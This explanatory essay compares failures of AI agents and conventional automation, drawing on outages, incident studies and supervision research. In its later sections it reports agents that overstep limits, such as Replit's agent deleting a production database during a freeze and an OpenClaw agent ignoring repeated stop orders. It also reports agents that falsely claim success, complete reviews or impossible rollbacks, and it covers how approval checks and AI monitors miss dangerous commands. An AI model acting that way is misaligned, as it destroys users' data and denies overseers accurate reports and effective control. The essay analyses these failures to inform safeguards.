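### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a set of online office services that includes Exchange Online for email and Teams for chat and meetings. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that it has about 430 million users and that the outage of 12–13 November lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and caused problems in more than 70 countries. Some British hospitals cancelled operations. The Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated the losses at about $7 billion, though any estimate made so soon after an outage is rough. Microsoft ruled out both an attack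 and AI tools as causes, so the case is about conventional automation.

The fault was in Microsoft's network gateways, the servers that receive users' connections and pass them on to services such as email. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), its final account, and press reports based on it give this sequence:

1. In July, Microsoft changed the gateway software to fix an earlier problem. The change contained a defect that, under certain loads, made tasks queue for the same locked resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used different traffic patterns and older machines with fewer processor cores, which were less susceptible. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.
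2. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out. Software automatically moved Teams traffic to the gateways that Exchange Online was using.
3. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was offline while Microsoft installed a new version of the service.
4. At 16:20 UTC, with North American traffic at its peak, the main outage began. As servers stopped responding, traffic-management software redirected their users to the remaining servers. The extra load triggered the same defect there.
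5. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American gateway servers were unresponsive. The software then sent traffic to other regions, and the failure followed it.

Earlier reports differ on some of these points. Microsoft's preliminary account called the Exchange Online gateway "primary", while IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which follows the final report, calls it "redundant". In both versions, Teams moved onto the gateway that carried email. The preliminary account also seemed to apply the 80% figure to the whole fleet, and it attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before instead of planned maintenance.

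Redirecting traffic can turn a few failures into a general one. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 800, or 80 each. If one fails, the other nine handle 89 each. If two fail, the other eight handle exactly 100 each. Customers don't notice these first two failures, but if a third server fails, redirection sends the remaining seven 114 requests each, so they fail as well. Microsoft's servers were more fragile than these, since the defect could stop them under loads they should have handled easily.

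Barriers between the gateway's thousands of "capacity units" should have contained the damage, but they failed because of what Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge, called "a separate issue". iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* notes that he didn't describe it. The July defect explains why the servers failed but not why the barriers did, which leaves a large gap in the public explanation.

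Engineers received a high-priority alert as the outage began. According to El Cronista (2026), Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours later, that the servers were overloaded because so many others had gone down, not because more people were using the service. By then, most of the damage had already happened. Responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats while struggling to keep track of their theories and decisions, according to a Reuters account published in The Korea Times as *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026).

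The failure's reach also slowed the recovery. When engineers restarted a server, waiting traffic swamped it and it stopped responding again. Microsoft's automated recovery wasn't built for so many simultaneous failures, and its usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change from months earlier. The engineers wrote an update to restore the old code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. They first succeeded in reversing the change, on part of the fleet, at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began.

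Autonomy and speed both contributed to the spread. No person decided whether to send traffic from a failing server to a healthy one, or whether to stop when the healthy ones also failed, and the failures spread faster than engineers could diagnose them. But neither autonomy nor speed would have done much harm if the receiving servers had not had the same defect.

Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna defending the redirection, which he said happens often and "is normally what makes the service resilient". He is probably right, but he also told colleagues that the component had used up "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Spread evenly over ten years, the downtime would have been less than two and a half hours a year. Hospitals and airlines can plan around short interruptions much more easily than around a lost day.

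### A shared defect and a shared situation

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a simpler case, because the machines failed without passing any load to one another. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it regularly sent customers small configuration files describing new threats. In its root cause analysis, published that August, the company explained that one part of its software expected 21 pieces of information while another supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm until the July file became the first to use the twenty-first piece. Each computer that loaded the file tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and crashed.

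CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, fewer than 1% of the total. Many couldn't start up properly to receive a corrected file, so staff had to repair them one at a time, which took much longer than the fault had taken to spread.

If 8.5 million administrators had each written their own configuration file, some would certainly have made errors, probably more in total than CrowdStrike did, but they would not all have made the same error within 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off during that time were unaffected, so even an accidental difference in timing gave some protection.

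On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. A few days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

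This could happen without any error in the code, because the cars met the same situation at the same time and relied on the same remote staff. In an invented example, the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour. That makes about 17 requests a minute, so the staff keep up. If every car starts asking every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 80. A service that works well for scattered problems can therefore fail when they coincide.

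Human drivers also faced the dark signals, and many surely hesitated or drove badly, but each could decide when to go without waiting for a central office. The Waymo cars blocked traffic collectively when they reached the limit of what they could decide on their own. Waymo responded partly by increasing their autonomy, giving the software more information about power cuts so that it could act more decisively. Speed had little to do with the failure, since the problem was stationary cars.

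The stoppage is consistent with Waymo's low crash rate. Blocking a junction is much less serious than hitting someone, and stopping when unsure may well prevent crashes. But the crash rate wouldn't show that many cars had stopped together on one night.

### Correlated errors across language models

Research on language models, which most AI agents run on, suggests that using models from different developers would do less to prevent common-cause failures among agents than companies might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

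Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Their measure corrects for accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right will agree most of the time anyway.

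The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the *r* in the variance formula describes how often they are wrong together. Some of the agreement may come from faulty tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models can both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. As a model makes fewer real errors, such questions make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

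Later work found that models also respond similarly to tasks with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the responses compared time to either a river or a weaver. This repetition is harmless, but it suggests that different brands of model can have much the same habits, probably because they learned from overlapping text.

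None of these studies gave agents operational work, such as repairing a database with faulty credentials. An agent's actions also depend on its instructions, its tools and the state of the system it is working on, all of which vary between companies, so thousands of agents built on one model won't necessarily all delete something at the same time. The stronger concern is an event that affects them all at once, such as an update to the model or a misleading error message from a cloud provider they all use. No published estimate of *r* exists for such cases, and the table shows how much difference it makes whether *r* is closer to 0.01 or 0.1.

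### What people share

People's errors aren't fully independent either, because staff learn from the same manuals, follow the same procedures and copy one another. Slips are likely to be scattered, since they depend on a person's attention at a given moment. Mistakes are more likely to be shared, because trained operators who follow the same wrong procedure will all make the same error.

In the best-known experiment on this, reported in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Engineers had hoped that such programs could check one another, because their authors would make unrelated errors. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but on 1,255 of the inputs more than one failed, far more than would be expected if the programs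 failed independently. Some inputs were harder than others, and different people had made mistakes in the same places.

A single person can also cause a very widespread failure. *This is what caused the recent huge Microsoft 365 and Teams outage* (Moore, 2023) describes a planned change to one router in Microsoft's worldwide network. A command caused that router to send messages to all the others, which couldn't forward traffic correctly while they recalculated their routes. Customers had connection problems for more than five hours. Microsoft hadn't fully vetted the command for that type of router, an ordinary lapse in procedure. The connections between the routers determined how far the damage spread, whether a person or a script entered the command.

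This partly supports the ordinary-failure view. But one person's slip can affect everything only if a company has centralised that person's work, whereas copying a program centralises its design by default. The correlation between human errors is also limited, because even people who share a bad manual follow it at different times, and some ignore it.

### Staged rollout and diverse systems

Engineers can limit how far a fault spreads without making each operator more reliable. In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a small group of machines, watches for trouble, and extends it to larger groups only if none appears. If CrowdStrike had sent its July file to 1% of the affected machines first and paused, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already staged new versions of its main software, but it began staging these configuration files only after the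 crash.

Staged rollouts work best for defects that cause harm quickly. Microsoft's July change went through a staged rollout. *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the preliminary report as saying that the change spread worldwide over several weeks, "during which time no issues were observed". If the conditions that trigger a defect arise once every 90 days on average, a week of monitoring has only about a 7% chance of catching it (1 − e^(−7/90)). The chance is even lower if the trigger needs a load that occurs only across the full fleet.

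The rollout system can also become a shared dependency. In September 2020, a defect in Microsoft's staged-deployment software sent an update meant for an internal test group straight to the live sign-in service. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020) reports that only 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded for most of the incident. The defect had also corrupted the data needed for an automatic rollback, so engineers had to reverse the update by hand. According to CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, a software defect also contributed to the October 2025 outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, by letting a faulty configuration get around the safety checks.

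Releasing updates in stages slows the spread of repairs as well as faults. The Korea Times reports that Microsoft took five to six days to deliver an urgent fix worldwide in a separate recent incident. Jason Henderson, the executive responsible for Microsoft 365's core services, now wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe deployment everywhere within an hour. If the company divided that hour into six equal stages, it would have ten minutes in each to notice a problem. Ten minutes would have been enough to catch the CrowdStrike defect, but not the July one.

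Using systems with different designs protects against defects that staging misses. Microsoft had two separately designed gateway systems. During the outage, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch from the faulty one to the other, and they recovered earlier. Exchange Online couldn't switch, and most of its users had no email for almost a day. The services differed in other ways too, but the contrast is good evidence that a second design helps if a service can switch to it.

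The second design also helped start the outage, because Teams had moved from one gateway system to the other that morning. Two systems that can take over each other's work are not fully separate. To loosen this connection, Microsoft plans to restrict Teams failovers to the affected regions by the end of 2026 and give different services their own gateway resources by March 2027, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma*. It also plans to use load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the servers can handle the rest. In the ten-server example, the seven surviving servers could turn away 100 of the 800 requests and keep serving the other 700.

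Servers in separate groups can't share spare capacity. Suppose the ten servers form two groups of five, and each group receives 400 requests a second. If two servers in one group failed, the other three would each have to handle 133 requests a second, so that group would go down and half the customers would lose service. In the shared pool, the same two failures would affect nobody. But a third failure would take down the whole pool, while in the divided system the second group would keep running. Dividing the servers would therefore give the company more partial outages and fewer complete ones, whereas critics of automation fear fewer partial outages and more complete ones.

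## Whether the errors differ in kind and are harder to notice and undo

Dividing a system into separate groups limits how far a fault spreads, but someone still has to notice it and repair the damage. People who think automation creates new kinds of failure often add that its errors are harder to notice and undo. Either claim can be true without the other, because a familiar error may stay hidden longer when an agent makes it, and an unfamiliar one may be obvious at once.

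### The same categories at low and high autonomy

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents to find out how failures change as autonomy rises. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections of press-reported cases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for known agent products, entries tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then kept only cases that involved a deployed agent, actual harm, and a breakdown between the agent and the people around it. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants. Some of the incidents also involve attackers, so not all of them are operational failures.

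The team coded an incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent led while people delegated, approved or watched. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They ended up with 12 failure modes, and one incident can involve several.

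The two researchers then coded the same 139 incidents independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when a category is rare. If the two coders each marked a random tenth of the incidents, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 95% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.72. The team's kappas were between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. These are high, but the coders had helped write the definitions.

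All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. The researchers concluded that greater autonomy changed the form of a failure more often than its category. The table shows the six modes that matter most for operational failures, with each count given as a share of all incidents at that level.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | How the form changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds what the user delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) | From altering a photo too much to buying something unasked |
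| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) | From one hidden action to a whole hidden task |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) | From a wrong output to an error carried into later steps |
| No timely intervention | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) | From a false news alert to a completed deletion |
| An attempt to stop the agent fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) | From a chatbot that ignores objections to a process that keeps running |
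| No effective repair | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) | From a false statement that returns to an action nobody can reverse |

"No timely intervention" means people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it before it takes effect. High-autonomy incidents account for 54 of the 60 cases in this category. Some of these agents acted faster than anyone could react, as at PocketOS, which is a problem of speed. Others carried out a consequential action without pausing for approval, which is a problem of autonomy. The study has no separate counts for the two.

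The team warns that its counts describe the public record, not how often each failure happens in use. This matters most for undetected failures, because a failure that nobody ever noticed cannot appear in either collection. Only 38 of those 152 cases were at high autonomy, but this does not rule out the possibility that agents' errors are harder to notice. The incidents also span a decade, and the high-autonomy ones mostly come from its later years, so some of the differences may reflect newer products.

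The finding that no new category was needed is also weaker than it looks. The team built the categories from mostly low-autonomy cases and acknowledges that this partly explains the result. Every incident involves an AI system, so the study compares more autonomous systems with less autonomous ones and cannot show whether either kind fails differently from a person.

### Defects in the software that runs agents

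Another way to look for new kinds of failure is to examine the code around the model. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted fixes from 40 popular open-source Python projects. They closely examined a random sample of 385, drawn in proportion to the number from each type of project, and identified 34 types of fault in four groups.

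| Group | Faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A library that doesn't work on Windows, an error that the program hides |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Wrong model settings, an agent that doesn't stop |
| Context and memory | 67 | Data in an unexpected format |
| Tools and integration | 62 | A badly formed request to another service, a missing password |

These figures add up to 370, not 385, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The most common root cause was a mismatch between data formats (28.0%), followed by changes in outside software that a project depends on (21.9%), trouble keeping track of an agent's state (14.1%), and unstable connections to AI models (11.6%).

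Shah and colleagues say that these faults "differ fundamentally" from those in traditional software because an agent relies on a language model whose output varies, keeps track of its state over many steps and calls outside tools. Mismatches are plausibly so common because a model's loosely structured text often has to pass into a program that accepts only an exact format. But the researchers did not collect a comparison sample from ordinary software. They surveyed 145 developers of agent systems, who gave the fault types an average relevance of 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% said that the list covered the faults they had met. The survey shows that the faults are familiar to people who build agents, but it does not establish that other software lacks them.

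Any programmer would recognize many of the examples, such as a filename that is too long or a library that stopped working after an update. Someone could test the claim by sorting a matched sample of conventional projects into the same categories. Until then, the study better supports the view that these are ordinary failures. But it covers only part of the dispute, because an agent can delete a production database while all the code around it works as designed.

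The usual symptoms in the sample were data errors, crashes and failed installations. Odd behaviour by the agent, which often occurs without a crash, made up 6.8%. These findings don't suggest that most faults are silent, but here too the sample includes only faults that someone had noticed and fixed.

### Three routes to late detection

An error can escape notice because **the output looks correct**. Wang and colleagues describe an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department with help from an AI model. It contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. This failure didn't require autonomy or speed, because people at the firm had the text and could have checked it.

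An error found late can also be harder to undo because later steps build on it. Suppose a task has ten steps and an error is equally likely in any of them. If someone checks after every step, only one step needs redoing. If someone checks only at the end, an average of 5.5 steps need redoing, including the one with the error. Autonomy determines how many steps pass between checks, while speed only shortens the time they take. An agent that finishes all ten steps in a minute leaves the error undiscovered for at most a minute, while a contractor working alone might leave it for two weeks.

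Noticing an error quickly helps little if the work has already reached other people. An agent made by Lovable, whose tool builds web applications, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. The publishing process didn't catch the error, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Finally, an error can go unnoticed because **the agent gives a wrong account of its own work**. Someone who delegates a long task may read only the final message, so a false statement there can hide an error they would have seen by watching. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misdescribed what it had done. In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that one file still lacked the change.

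### What Replit's agent said about recovery

The Replit deletion of July 2025 shows that an agent can describe its error correctly but be wrong about whether the damage can be undone. Jason Lemkin, a founder using Replit's agent, had repeatedly told it not to change anything. After deleting his production database, the agent reported that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". It also falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible.

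The false statement was therefore more likely to keep Lemkin from undoing the failure than from noticing it. If he had believed it, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given them up, and a failure he could undo would have become permanent.

An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive, although press coverage at the time described this agent as lying. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that control simulated bodies and found that some reported success without having made any progress. An agent may misjudge the state of the task, or it may report success by default when it stops, and the test could not distinguish between these causes. Better access to the state of the system would help an agent that misjudges it, but not one that reports success regardless of what it finds.

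### How often agents report success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service tasks by models from eight families. A program checked the database after each run, and it was in the wrong state after 1,730 of them. The agent claimed success in 616 of these runs, admitted failure in 753 and gave an ambiguous answer in the rest. Advani assigned these labels by searching for typical phrases, and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked.

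Agents reported 45% of their failures as successes in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This suggests that a second party with independent access to the facts prevents most false reports, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

These percentages are shares of failures, so they look alarming even when most runs succeed. The 616 false reports were about 6% of all 9,876 runs. If the agents also claimed success in every run that did succeed, about 7% of their success claims were false (616 out of 8,762). A company could probably tolerate that rate for restaurant bookings, but not for backups.

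Advani found a higher rate, 75.8% of failures, in a second set of tasks using personal apps. But the models tested were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the figure excludes runs in which the agent stopped without reporting anything.

More recent models did badly on a test of thoroughness. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. The tasks included a security audit and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model could handle all the text in the files at once. They compared each agent's final message with the transcript of its actions, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

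| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files and said so | 152 | 13% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

The agents gave a misleading account in 622 of the 774 incomplete reviews, or 80%. The share ranged from 59% to 96% across models. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered everything.

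Other results vary widely with the task. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests of agents on websites that researchers had altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared almost every run finished, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one case, an agent received a forged confirmation that a product return had succeeded and stopped without checking the order. The Citigroup trader made a similar error in 2022 by relying on a total from a broken price feed.

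At the other extreme, most success claims were correct in *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robot arms. One agent was correct in 54 of 55 claims, another in 36 of 37 and a third in 30 of 34. These agents had camera images and contact feedback to judge the result by. A reliable view of the outcome may affect the accuracy of such claims as much as the model does.

None of these studies gave the same work to people. A tired employee who signs off on 200 documents may also have skipped some, and few employers know how often this happens. The studies show that an agent's report is weak evidence that it finished a task, but they don't show that a person's report is stronger.

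### Logs as an aid to detection

Smyth and colleagues could catch the false claims only because each agent left a complete record of its searches and the text it had read. A person reviewing the same files may leave a record of their commands and edits, but not of which paragraphs they read. The fuller record is an advantage for agents because a program can compare a claim with a transcript in seconds.

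However, the comparison must use the right evidence. Advani also tested whether other AI models could spot the false successes in customer service by reading the records. Detectors were scored on how often they rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No AI judge scored above 0.65, even with a full description of the task, because the judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83. In the personal-app tasks, a similar classifier using only the sequence of logged actions reached 0.95, while the AI judges reached 0.54. Companies would have to train such classifiers on their own tasks, and these scores may not carry over.

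A log also has to exist in a usable form. One developer in Shah and colleagues' survey complained that "we cannot easily see the intermediate reasoning steps or tool interactions". Five of the faults in their sample were in monitoring itself, including one that recorded the wrong database figures. A log can also accurately record false information. The transcript of the forged product return would show a successful reply from the server, so only checking the order itself would have revealed the failure.

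Logs mainly shorten the time it takes to detect an error after an action, and only if a person or program reads them. Nobody read the warning emails at Knight Capital, for example. Fast agents produce more records than people can follow, so another program usually has to read them.

### Human errors that stay hidden

Human errors can also go unnoticed for years. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt in which a spreadsheet formula left five countries out of an average. The error became public only in 2013, after a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, examined the spreadsheet. It was a slip in Reason's sense, and it stayed hidden because the result looked plausible, as in the Deloitte report.

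GitLab's backups failed just as quietly, and Knight's engineers overlooked their own defect for seven years, although it was latent until the day it caused harm.

These cases show that late detection is not unique to agents. They can't show whether errors by people or by agents go unnoticed longer, because people choose famous examples for being extreme. A comparison would need the dates when each error began and when someone recognised it, for people and agents doing similar work. Neither incident study provides this data.

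### Undoing an action

Wang and colleagues found that errors are repaired differently when a system is highly autonomous. Someone can in principle correct a chatbot's false statement, but the correction may not last. Microsoft's Copilot resumed making false accusations against a German journalist three days after the company had removed them. Repairing the damage from an agent's action depends on what the action left behind. Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's temporary files but deleted everything on a user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

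Agents can also irreversibly lose things other than data. One agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a member other than its user from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That person had never used the agent, so nobody had asked whether they accepted the risk.

These contrasts are between statements and actions, not between people and machines. A person who types the command that bypasses the recycle bin loses the same files. Reporting an error promptly and honestly does little to undo it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test one, destroyed its database and reported the error itself. The backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that months of editing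 work were lost after someone gave an agent access to a production server.

The ordinary-failure view is therefore strong on reversibility, because whether an error can be undone depends more on permissions and separate copies than on who issued the command. Autonomy still matters because it lets a system take more actions before anyone considers whether they can be undone.

### Checking the result instead of the report

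The ordinary-failure view, which treats agents and people as operators who need the same controls, needs some revision on how errors are detected. Organisations often accept an employee's word that routine work is complete, but a manager usually has other evidence as well, such as the employee's past record, conversations during the job and questions from colleagues. When an agent works with high autonomy, its final message may be the only evidence anyone looks at, so if that message is false, no other check remains to catch the error.

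This gives some support to a narrower version of the view that automation creates failures of its own. False reports of finished work are not new, but more depends on them when agents work autonomously. A company can reduce that dependence by inspecting the result directly. For example, trying to restore a backup every week would reveal that it was empty, whether a person or an agent had reported it complete.

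Some work can't be checked from its result. Nobody can tell from an approved contract whether the reviewer read page 40. If the reviewer was an agent, the company can search the transcript, but if it was a person, the company usually has to take their word or pay someone else to read the contract.

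## Whether supervision and existing safeguards still work

Companies designed most of their safeguards for human staff. A second engineer approves a change, a supervisor watches a screen, and software asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. If these safeguards also work on automated systems, the ordinary-failure view is largely right, and companies mainly need to apply them properly. But some may work only when actions happen at a human pace, or only because the person acting also uses judgement. Replacing that person with an automated system would then weaken the safeguards, even if the rules stayed the same.

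### Monitoring a reliable machine

Bainbridge had argued that people are poor monitors of automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested a version of this idea on 40 people using a desktop flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, the participants did a tracking task by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

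After about 20 minutes, the people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching failures it missed. The researchers called this "complacency". But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. The problem therefore seems to come from dividing attention between a consistent machine and other work.

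People who supervise AI agents are often in this position because they delegate a task so they can do something else. Autonomy makes this possible, and it would happen with a slow agent too.

### Taking back control of a car

Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to do so. People took over faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device such as a phone.

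*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over control across the studies, with individual studies' averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than 600 metres in 19.79. The longest times probably come from unhurried handovers, since urgency speeds people up. Even so, a warning timed for the average driver will be too short for drivers who take much longer.

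A longer warning helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while those warned very early may treat the warning as a false alarm.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars that controlled their own speed and steering but needed constant supervision by the driver. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, so many drivers were paying attention. But taking control didn't immediately make them safer. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

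The study doesn't compare these takeovers with late braking in an ordinary car, where the driver would also get closer before the brakes took effect. It also includes only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't. Still, a safety plan that assumes the danger ends when a person takes control is too optimistic.

### Approving an agent's actions

Until recently, Claude Code asked most users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous.

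In a better test of supervision, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But low stakes would reduce care throughout a session, and the decline during a session looks like fatigue. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. A faster agent adds to the problem because it produces more requests for the same person to read.

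People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them about a whole plan. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when needed.

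That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't show how often users prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also can't prevent harm unless it comes before the harmful command finishes.

Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, uses a second AI model to screen risky actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding them would have raised the total to 943.

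Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on real cases, in which the check did somewhat worse. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had authorised. Anthropic calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". This is consistent with the later study, since most of the testers were not reviewing carefully.

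Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that 11% of the planted commands still got past the automatic check. Willison would rather run agents without access to anything they could use to cause harm.

### The OpenClaw email deletions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched an agent delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent used OpenClaw, an open-source tool, and ran on a Mac mini. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. These instructions had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

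Yue's screenshot of the conversation, as described by Willison (2026), shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept running commands to clear out old messages. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox and that Yue had to run to the computer.

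Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) cites a reply to her post saying the word "stop" alone would have halted the agent, but cautions that the story might not be true. If the reply is right, the agent had an emergency stop, but even a safety specialist didn't know how to use it under pressure.

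Autonomy let the agent go from making suggestions to deleting messages without its user's approval, and speed increased the damage from each minute of delay. She tried to stop it by sending more messages, which the agent had to interpret. Shutting down the program on the computer doesn't depend on that interpretation.

Cases like this support the argument that a written instruction does not reliably prevent an agent from taking an action. The instruction is part of the text that influences what the model does next, and the model can misread or lose it. A safeguard outside the model, such as a mail server that blocks all deletions, does not depend on the model following the instruction.

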